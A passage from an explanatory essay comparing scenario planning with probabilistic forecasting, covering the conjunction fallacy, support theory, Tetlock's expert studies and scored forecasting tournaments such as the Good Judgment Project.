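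Scenarios succeed as preparation if the people who use them make better decisions than they otherwise would have, whichever future arrives, after subtracting the resources spent preparing for the futures that did not. A school fire drill is similar, in that it doesn't predict a fire and its success depends on how fast the children get out if there is one. This kind of success is much harder to measure than a forecast's accuracy, which leaves room for abuse. A planner can take credit when one of four scenarios comes true and say that none was a prediction when all four miss. Shell's reputation owes something to both preparation and accuracy, since people admire the company for having foreseen a shock even though its scenarios were supposedly not predictions.

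Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued for preparation in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (2005), a talk to a computing conference. He told his audience to work out several credible scenarios rather than accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. His own scenarios still started from a trend, the long exponential growth in computing power. In one scenario the growth ends in collapse, in another it levels off, and in a third it continues until machines surpass people. In a fourth, computers make law enforcement ubiquitous. He also listed symptoms to watch for. If growth were leveling off, for instance, programs would become more bloated for less benefit, and there would be more failures of enormous software projects.

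This is a sensible use of a trend. A forecaster who extends a curve has to bet that it will continue, whereas Vinge's listeners could ask what they would do if it stopped. He admitted that his scenarios did not cover every possible surprise, and he expressed only a "hope" that they would leave people more flexible than a bet on one vision of the future. He also said he thought the third scenario was the most likely one that was not a disaster.

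### Should a scenario carry a probability?

Vinge went some way toward giving his scenarios probabilities when he ranked them. Many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities. James Derbyshire defends the refusal in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle. In Shackle's view, people construct the future through imagination, so planners should ask how plausible an outcome is, with particular attention to the extremes, instead of spreading probabilities over a list of outcomes that cannot be complete.

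In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It grouped them into four families according to whether the world became more global or more regional, and whether it put economic growth or the environment first. The report did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios, combined with uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions, gave a projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

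Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge the danger from such a range without knowing how likely its parts were. If the experts declined to estimate this, he argued, people who knew less would do so. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, but emissions depend on choices that societies have yet to make, and nobody can repeat an experiment on the world economy. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace honest uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

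Each side had identified a real problem. A town choosing the height of a sea wall will give the high scenarios some weight, whether or not anyone writes it down. But there is no neutral way to assign the missing probabilities. Treating four stories as equally likely gives each of them 25 percent. If the writers then split one story into two variants, the same rule gives those variants a combined 40 percent, even though nothing in the world has changed.

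The use of a later scenario supports Schneider's prediction about users. In 2011 climate modelers published four new pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it implies in 2100, 8.5 watts per square meter. It was a high-end case for a world without climate policy, but many studies called it "business as usual", which readers take to mean the likely outcome. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the label in *Nature* in 2020, noting that the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. They asked researchers to stop presenting it as the expected result of no further climate policy. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of it and that it was still useful up to the middle of the century.

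The two claims are compatible, because a pathway can match 15 years of emissions and still contain an implausible amount of coal in 2090. Researchers have good reason to use an extreme case when they study how much heat a power grid can withstand, but to report expected damage they need to know how likely that case is. Readers had inferred a likelihood from the label that the modelers never assigned. None of this shows that experts could have supplied good probabilities in 2001, which Grübler and Nakicenovic doubted.

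### Do scenarios improve judgment?

By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning. Yet *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) could find only three experiments on whether the method influences managers' judgment, all of them with students. One field study had linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but strong companies may be more likely to adopt it.

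The best-known experiments are in Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students forecast quantities relevant to a business issue of their choice, such as profit margins or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. This is probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow, but there was no control group to show that the scenarios caused it. The effect also depends on the task. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, ranges could shrink when Schoemaker asked people for reasons why an extreme outcome might occur, because they did not believe their own reasons. He suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a detailed story seems more probable than it should and so leads overconfident people to take seriously a future they would have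 dismissed.

Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996, in an experiment that did have a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast such things as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago 50 years ahead, and those who had read at least one scenario were more confident than those who had read none. The students knew less about these subjects than the MBA students knew about business, which may explain part of the difference. Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* describes an experiment in which people seemed to discount whichever scenario did not fit the latest sales figure. They read even more meaning into random movements than people usually do, and their estimates became less accurate.

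Phadnis and colleagues studied professionals instead, in three day-long workshops at American transport agencies. Executives, officials and other invited experts assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports, looking 30 years ahead. Each expert answered a questionnaire in advance, spent the morning in a group that studied one scenario, and answered the questions again. In the afternoon the groups compared all the scenarios, and the experts answered a third time.

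Seeing several scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident overall. At an ocean port, average confidence was 81.1 percent before the workshop and 81.4 percent after it, although 70 percent of the individual judgments changed. In the morning session, when each expert saw only one scenario, opinions tended to move in the direction that scenario favored. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in the investment's favor. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were against. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organization, so an expert's scenario contained no special evidence about the region's future. Part of the pattern was built in, because the experts' own votes decided what counted as useful, but it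 is still a reason to be cautious about reading only one scenario, however well made.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, which ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. They chose the least flexible strategy 65 percent of the time before the workshop and 50 percent afterwards. Choices of one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent, and choices of the most flexible rose from 7 to 11 percent.

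This is the most direct evidence that scenarios affect preparation, and it comes from people who make such decisions for a living. But the agencies needed everyone's advice, so none of the workshops had a control group. Some answers would have changed between two sittings anyway, and participants could see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. The study also could not show that the flexible plans were better, because that depends on how the next 30 years turn out. Even after a day of looking at different futures, the experts made the least flexible choice half the time, perhaps because they thought America's worn-out roads and railways would need the money whatever happened.

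## Why do detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are?

A well-made story can change what people expect without giving them new evidence, as seems to have happened at the transport workshops. People tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together. Adding a detail often improves the fit but can never make the whole story more probable.

### The arithmetic of a story

Suppose a writer describes in seven steps how fusion power reaches the grid. An experiment produces more energy than it uses, a company designs a plant around it, the reactor walls survive the radiation, regulators license the plant, banks finance it, its electricity undercuts gas, and other utilities order copies. Suppose also that each step has an 80 percent chance once all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent. Each step is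 likely, but at least one will probably fail. The story would have an even chance only if each step had a probability of about 91 percent.

An eighth step with a 95 percent chance would lower the total to 20 percent. Even a step that was certain to follow would only leave it unchanged. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which B happens, so A and B together cannot be more probable than B. This is true whether or not A and B are connected.

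The 21 percent is the probability that the whole story comes true. Fusion could also reach the grid by a route the writer never thought of, so the chance that it gets there is at least 21 percent and may be much higher.

### What a plausible cause does to a forecast

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) named the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. In its best-known example, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". On average, doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability did the same. When people learned only that the woman was 31, almost all avoided the error. The fuller description had led the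 others to judge how well each statement suited Linda rather than its probability.

The detail added to a scenario is usually a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the combination, presumably because age helps to explain heart attacks. The error rate fell to 29 percent when the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man.

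Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50 percent did, although this version excludes murders for revenge or in self-defense. In other problems of this type, a motive tended to raise the estimate if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted, which are the qualities a good scenario writer looks for in a cause.

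Professional forecasters make the same error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few large answers, was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed forecast seemed over three times as likely. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely a suspension would be *if* the Soviets invaded, and that this much higher probability raises their estimate for the pair.

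This result is limited evidence that the forecasters reasoned badly. They chose from nine fixed answers that included 0.1 and 0.5 percent, so the typical difference was about one step on the scale. No one answered both questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. The invasion may also have reminded the second group of a danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's 0.14 percent was too low. Another question from the same test fits this explanation. The forecasters put the probability of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, or 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman thought the gap was smaller here because anyone who imagines such a fall will think of high prices anyway.

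The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that the conjunction fallacy results partly from how questions are worded. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews his claim that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies, such as how many men out of a hundred, instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found wordings that reduced the error, but asking for percentages was not enough to prevent it. When they asked 147 students what percentage of the men surveyed had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group.

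People also make this error when money is at stake and nobody mentions probability. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an experiment in which students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of colors from a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played, 65 percent bet on a green followed by a particular sequence of five rolls rather than on those five rolls alone. The longer sequence can never come up without the shorter one, but it looks more like the output of a mostly green die. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other students written arguments for each choice, 76 percent picked the correct argument. People can follow the rule when someone points it out, but scenarios usually come without such an explanation.

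Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they called using them as the main way to estimate probabilities "highly misleading". They also noted that scenarios favor the success of a plan, which happens through a series of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways. If seven things must go right and each has a 90 percent chance given the others, the plan has a 48 percent chance of working and a 52 percent chance of failing. Success makes one coherent story, while the 52 percent is divided among seven or more stories of failure, none of which looks very likely.

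### Support theory

Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, developed a theory that covers both possible mistakes in the Istanbul test, in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

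P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide to explain what happens when a description becomes more detailed. Let H be "homicide", and let Ha and Hs be homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger. Every homicide is one or the other, but

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

People judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen than when a single word covers them all. The total is higher still when they rate each item on the list separately and the ratings are added. This rise in judged probability is called the unpacking effect.

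Suppose someone has to judge whether a death was a homicide or an accident. If "homicide" has a support of 2 and "accident" has a support of 6, the judged probability of homicide is 2/(2 + 6), or 25 percent. If the question lists the two kinds of homicide, support for homicide might rise to 3 and its probability to 33 percent, even though she has learned nothing new about the death. If she rates each kind separately and adds the results, support might reach 4 and the probability 40 percent. If the question instead listed the kinds of accident, and this raised support for "accident" from 6 to 8, the probability of homicide would fall from 25 percent to 20 percent.

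The effect appears in physicians' judgments about patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, with the other three grouped together as "anything else": that he would die in the hospital, die within a year of leaving it, live between one and ten years, or live longer than ten. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164.

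The excess over 100 percent disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students in Toronto gave a patient a 78 percent chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another group gave the same patient a 21 percent chance of dying during it, for a total of 99 percent. This is evidence that people do not simply overrate the likelihood of whatever they are asked about. However, *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, a later paper by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100 percent even with two possibilities, which is inconsistent with support theory.

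Unpacking can also correct a mistake. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 physicians at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which got 50 percent on average. The other group's list had three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69 percent, and the estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31 percent to 16. The longer list helped any physician who had forgotten appendicitis. By contrast, each of the four groups who judged the heart patient gave its outcome a higher probability than that outcome's frequency in the medical literature.

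Wording can also affect decisions. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students who were about to fly to Bangkok. On average, they were willing to pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip. Insurance for the entire trip included everything in the other two, but it brought no particular attack to mind.

The enhancement effect, in which evidence that fits every possibility makes each one seem more likely, is perhaps more worrying for a scenario writer than unpacking. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course, and asked how likely each major was. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100 percent or less. The totals were higher when the course suited social scientists in general, such as statistics, than when it suited none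 of them, such as French literature. Similarly, a planner who finds realistic details for all four of her scenarios may easily come to believe more in each one, although the details don't favor any of them over the others.

### Tetlock's experiments with Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock tested the effect on political experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected their forecasts over almost 20 years. The distinction that best separated good forecasters from bad ones was between hedgehogs, who know one big idea and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually more accurate.

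Tetlock found that imagining several futures made experts rate every outcome as more likely, although scenario consultants claim that it makes people less overconfident. He had the experts work through many possible futures for Canada, including ways it could break up, and for the Japanese economy. According to a 2006 summary on Econlib, an economics site, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. The experts' forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

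Tetlock's account of the Canadian exercise resembles the homicide example. An expert starts with the vague idea that Canada might break up, then imagines Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta moving closer to the United States. Each development is easy to picture, and the other possibilities become harder to keep in mind.

Foxes who specialized in the country suffered the most, because they knew enough to fill in how Alberta might leave and were willing to consider that it could. An outsider has fewer details to add, and a hedgehog is likely to dismiss any story that conflicts with his main idea. The openness that usually helped foxes made them accept too many stories at once.

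Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent, but the estimates would still be distorted. Suppose an expert begins with a 60 percent chance that Canada stays together and 10 percent for each of four ways it could break up. After the exercise, she gives 62 percent to unity and 24 percent to each kind of breakup, a total of 158 percent. Rescaling turns these into about 39 percent for unity and 15 percent for each kind of breakup. Her overall probability of a breakup has risen from 40 percent to 61 percent, only because the exercise included more stories about breaking up than about staying together.

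The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the excess total because it depends on how events turned out. Canada stayed together, though in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. An exercise that makes upheaval seem more likely will reduce accuracy wherever upheaval doesn't happen, but it might have improved accuracy in the Soviet Union in 1990. A total of 158 percent would have been wrong whatever happened. When Tetlock and his colleagues later taught scenario thinking to entrants in a forecasting tournament, they warned against such totals.

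### The branches nobody drew

When people work from a written set of scenarios, they give too little probability to the futures it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Engineers use fault trees, which sort everything that could go wrong into branches, to estimate how often a complex system will fail. The full tree for the car had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and a last one for "all other problems".

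Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches of a fault tree. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of the main branches. The second group should have assigned the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half the amount needed. People who weren't mechanics did worse. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important, much as support theory would later predict.

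*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The third seems especially relevant to scenarios by a famous institute or a respected expert, because readers may assume that any future missing from the report was left out for a good reason.

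A set of four scenarios leaves out most possible futures, and it rarely includes a category for "something else". If all four scenarios about fusion involve giant reactors built by governments, a reader will probably give too little thought to small private ones. Adding a fifth scenario about private reactors would help, but it would also make that future seem more likely, perhaps too likely. The car study suggests naming the leftover category and asking what belongs in it before assigning probabilities.

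### The case against multiplying

In 2006, Yudkowsky warned futurists about the conjunction fallacy, which leads people to overrate long stories. He later argued that guarding against it by breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities often makes the outcome seem too unlikely, an error he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A particular story can be less likely than it sounds even if its ending is more likely than the multiplied steps suggest, so the two warnings are compatible.

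One of his examples was a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at about 2 percent. A 50 percent chance at each stage gives 1.6 percent overall. But a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the later stages should rise. If the six chances were instead 50, 65, 75, 85, 90 and 90 percent, his overall chance would be about 17 percent, or about ten times as high. To estimate the later chances correctly, the forecaster has to imagine what he would believe after seeing Trump survive the earlier stages, which is hard to do in advance.

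Shell's estimate of under 3 percent for the chance that three oil regions would all yield enough oil had a similar weakness, because it treated the regions as independent. A new drilling technique that worked in one region would probably have worked in the others. If the regions were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance would have been 30 percent, the same as for a single region.

The calculation also gives too low a probability when a listed step is not necessary. In the fusion story, the seven steps have a 21 percent chance of all succeeding. If any of them fails, another design or country might still get fusion onto the grid. If that happens in a third of the cases where a step fails, it adds 26 percentage points, and the chance of fusion power is 47 percent.

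People are reluctant to use probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so they can also underestimate the chance of a scenario with many likely steps. If ten steps each have a 98 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 82 percent, but someone who cautiously puts each at 85 percent will get 20 percent. A skeptic can lower the estimate further by listing more steps. Each new step also draws attention to another way to fail, which makes failure seem more likely, as vivid detail does for success.

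Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that someone frozen after death will one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk replied that he had avoided most of these mistakes. He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had looked for other routes to revival but found none that would add much. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before doing the calculation how high the answer would have to be for him to sign up. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising steps succeed, and that forecasts made this way therefore deserve less trust. In his first version, the categories for "other" failures had added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected.

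jefftk defended multiplying probabilities by pointing to how businesses estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something. They estimate the share who get past each step and multiply the shares, which he says works much better than guessing the final figure directly. This is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but a business can count how many of its thousands of visitors continue past each step. A forecaster estimating the chance that a frozen brain will be scanned a century from now has no such count, so small biases in each guess can go unnoticed and compound when the guesses are multiplied.

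### Too confident and too skeptical at once

A scenario writer is likely to be too confident in her own story. The causes she describes make the outcome seem more probable, the details seem to support it, and the alternatives are vague or missing. She is also likely to be too skeptical of futures that nobody has described and of outcomes that could come about in many different ways. Yudkowsky gives the example of human extinction, which could result from any of several disasters, including one nobody foresaw, but "one of many things might kill us" makes a poor story. Reassuring stories can mislead in the same way. An argument that a technology is safe because five safeguards will all hold is also a conjunction, and its detail can make people feel safer than they are.

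If the writer multiplies the probabilities of her steps instead of trusting the story, she will have a better idea of how unlikely the full sequence is. But she may then underestimate the chance of its ending if she treats linked steps as independent, makes every estimate a little too low, or forgets that other sequences could lead to the same ending.

These errors can partly cancel out. A writer who finds the fusion story convincing might give it a 50 percent chance and assume that fusion can't succeed any other way. Her forecast for fusion power is then 50 percent, close to the 47 percent calculated above, but her estimate for her own route is more than twice what it should be, and she has ruled out the others. If fusion arrives, it will more likely than not come by one of the routes she ruled out.

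## Which approach has been more accurate when forecasts were scored?

Both approaches have known biases, so finding out which is more accurate requires collecting forecasts of both kinds and comparing them with what happened. Finney asked for this research in 2005. A proper test on transformative technologies would take decades, so researchers have instead scored forecasts about politics, conflicts, energy costs and, over shorter periods, AI.

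### The Good Judgment Project

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that began in September 2011 as part of a tournament. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the tournament, and five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, built the experiment into its entry and described it in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014).

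The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to receive no training, a course on scenarios or a course on probability. Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned each volunteer to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see what others had predicted, or to join a team of up to 25 people who discussed the questions on a website.

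The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, keep more possibilities in mind and draw decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to give competing outcomes probabilities that total more than 100 percent. The probability course taught people to look for reference classes, to average the estimates of models, polls and expert panels, and to extend trends in quantities that change continuously. It warned them against being overconfident, neglecting base rates and noticing only the evidence that supports their own views.

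The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. They chose which questions to answer and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. By the end of the first year, 85 questions had closed.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. They added up the squared gaps for every possible answer to a question, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

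The table shows the average scores for forecasts made at different times, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
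| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each person chose, the researchers found that people trained in probability forecast more accurately than people trained in scenarios, who in turn forecast more accurately than people with no training. If the two courses had been equally good, a gap at least this large between them would have occurred by chance about 2.6 percent of the time (p = .026). The evidence that scenario training was better than no training was stronger.

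Both courses improved people's first forecasts. Averaged over the three ways of working, the first-week score was 0.43 with no training, 0.39 with scenario training and 0.37 with probability training. After that, the scenario course made almost no difference, while people who had taken the probability course still scored about 0.04 better than the untrained until the end. Perhaps imagining more futures helps when a question is new, but helps less once news begins to arrive.

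A lead of 0.04 is modest, equivalent in the middle weeks to giving the right answer a probability of about 59 percent instead of 57. In the second year, the researchers put the top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters scored 0.19 in the middle weeks, compared with 0.39 for untrained people working alone, which is like giving the right answer a probability of 69 percent instead of 56. They also made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone. Because the researchers had picked the superforecasters for their accuracy, the gap in scores doesn't measure the effect of teamwork or effort alone, but it is much larger than the difference between the two courses.

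A forecaster can use a base rate well and still get a terrible score. This happened in the first autumn with a question about whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so a single bad score is weak evidence against the method.

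### How far the result reaches

The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Over three months, most leaders keep their jobs and most borders stay where they are, so a forecaster who starts from how often such things change will usually do well without knowing much about the case. This advantage may shrink over thirty years because the causes of change have more time to operate.

Each course also combined several lessons, so the experiment can't show whether people who took the probability course gained from reference classes, from averaging polls and models, or from the warning about overconfidence. The scenario course warned people about the errors that scenarios tend to cause, so it didn't test ordinary storytelling. Tetlock's earlier exercise on Canada had no such warning, and it made experts less accurate. Scenario thinking with warnings therefore seems to have helped a little,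 and a package that included base rates seems to have helped slightly more.

The researchers compared the two courses directly for only one year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues explain in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that for the second year they kept only the methods that had worked best, which meant dropping the scenario course. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), a later paper from the same project, instead describes the researchers merging the two courses into one.

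The later paper also makes the advantage of probability training over scenario training less secure than the advantage of either over no training. It analyzes 384 people from the first year who forecast individually and attempted more than 30 questions. Those who took probability training and those who took scenario training both averaged 0.38, compared with 0.42 for people with no training. The larger experiment also included teams and people who could see others' forecasts, and judging by the table, much of probability training's lead seems to have come from them.

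Training continued to help in the next three years, improving scores by 12, 6 and 7 percent. But if the second-year course combined both sets of lessons, its success is not evidence that base rates work better than scenarios. In the third year the researchers also added political advice, including a reminder to consider accidents and other surprises.

In the fourth year, the researchers tried to find out which lessons mattered. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts that cited a comparison class, another name for a reference class, had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked and 0.49 for those from untrained forecasters. Forecasts that cited mathematical and statistical models also did well, averaging 0.26, while those that cited surprises averaged 0.40. When the researchers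 analyzed all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better accuracy.

This is encouraging for the outside view, but the principles were not randomly assigned. People may cite a comparison class when they know a subject well or when past cases are easy to find, and they might have forecast those questions accurately anyway. Even trained forecasters cited a comparison class in only 580 of their 6,714 explanations, or about 9 percent.

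### Forecasting conflicts from analogies

Another way to test the value of past cases is to ask experts for them directly. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions that parties would make in eight conflicts. Under their procedure, an expert lists as many similar conflicts as possible, rates how similar each is to the present one, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes now. An administrator then derives a forecast from these answers. For example, if an expert thinks a pay dispute most resembles an earlier one that ended in a strike, the administrator might forecast a strike, even if the expert's own hunch is different. The method resembles reference-class forecasting, but with a class of perhaps one or two cases.

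Experts who relied on unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and 60 percent when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people did not help, though people in the study of megaprojects forecast better after pooling their examples.

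The procedure may not fully explain the 60 percent figure, because experts who remember several similar conflicts, and took part in one, probably know more about conflicts in general. The sample was also small, at eight conflicts, and some may have had unusually good precedents. Still, the difference between 32 and 46 percent suggests that even a rough set of past cases can improve on an expert's intuition.

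Experts relying on that intuition could also misjudge their own accuracy. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes a companion study of unaided judgment. Experts were right in 28 percent of the 68 forecasts they had high confidence in, compared with 41 percent of the 35 they had low confidence in.

The same article mentions a rival method that did at least as well. In an earlier study, Green had people role-play the parties to a conflict and used the outcome as the forecast. This cut errors by 47 percent, while structured analogies reduced the share of wrong forecasts from 68 percent to 54 percent, a cut of about a fifth. Role-play takes an inside view, working out one case step by step from the interests of those involved, much as Shell's planners did with the oil-producing countries. The two studies may not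 be fully comparable, but for conflicts, this approach may be more accurate than the outside view's search for precedents.

### Forecasts over five to twenty-five years

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked professionals in the late 1980s about events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Collins explains that the experts usually divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Tetlock could then compare their answers with base-rate extrapolation, which gives each outcome a probability equal to how often it tends to happen.

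Experts had trouble beating this simple rule on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Reviewers often summarized this as experts doing no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues reject that summary, although Mellers and colleagues, in a paper Tetlock co-wrote, say the experts often struggled to beat even chance. The experts were also less accurate about more distant events.

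Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 questions that looked much further ahead, the last of which could not be scored until 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and back the declaration with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted 4 of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group as experts on nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 1997 group as experts on borders.

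The researchers compared them with two mechanical forecasts. One always predicted no change. The other gave every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that did change, which could be known only afterward. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are half those used in the tournament, because the researchers counted only the gap for the event itself.

| Subject and period | Share that changed | Flat base rate | No change | Non-experts | Experts |
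|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

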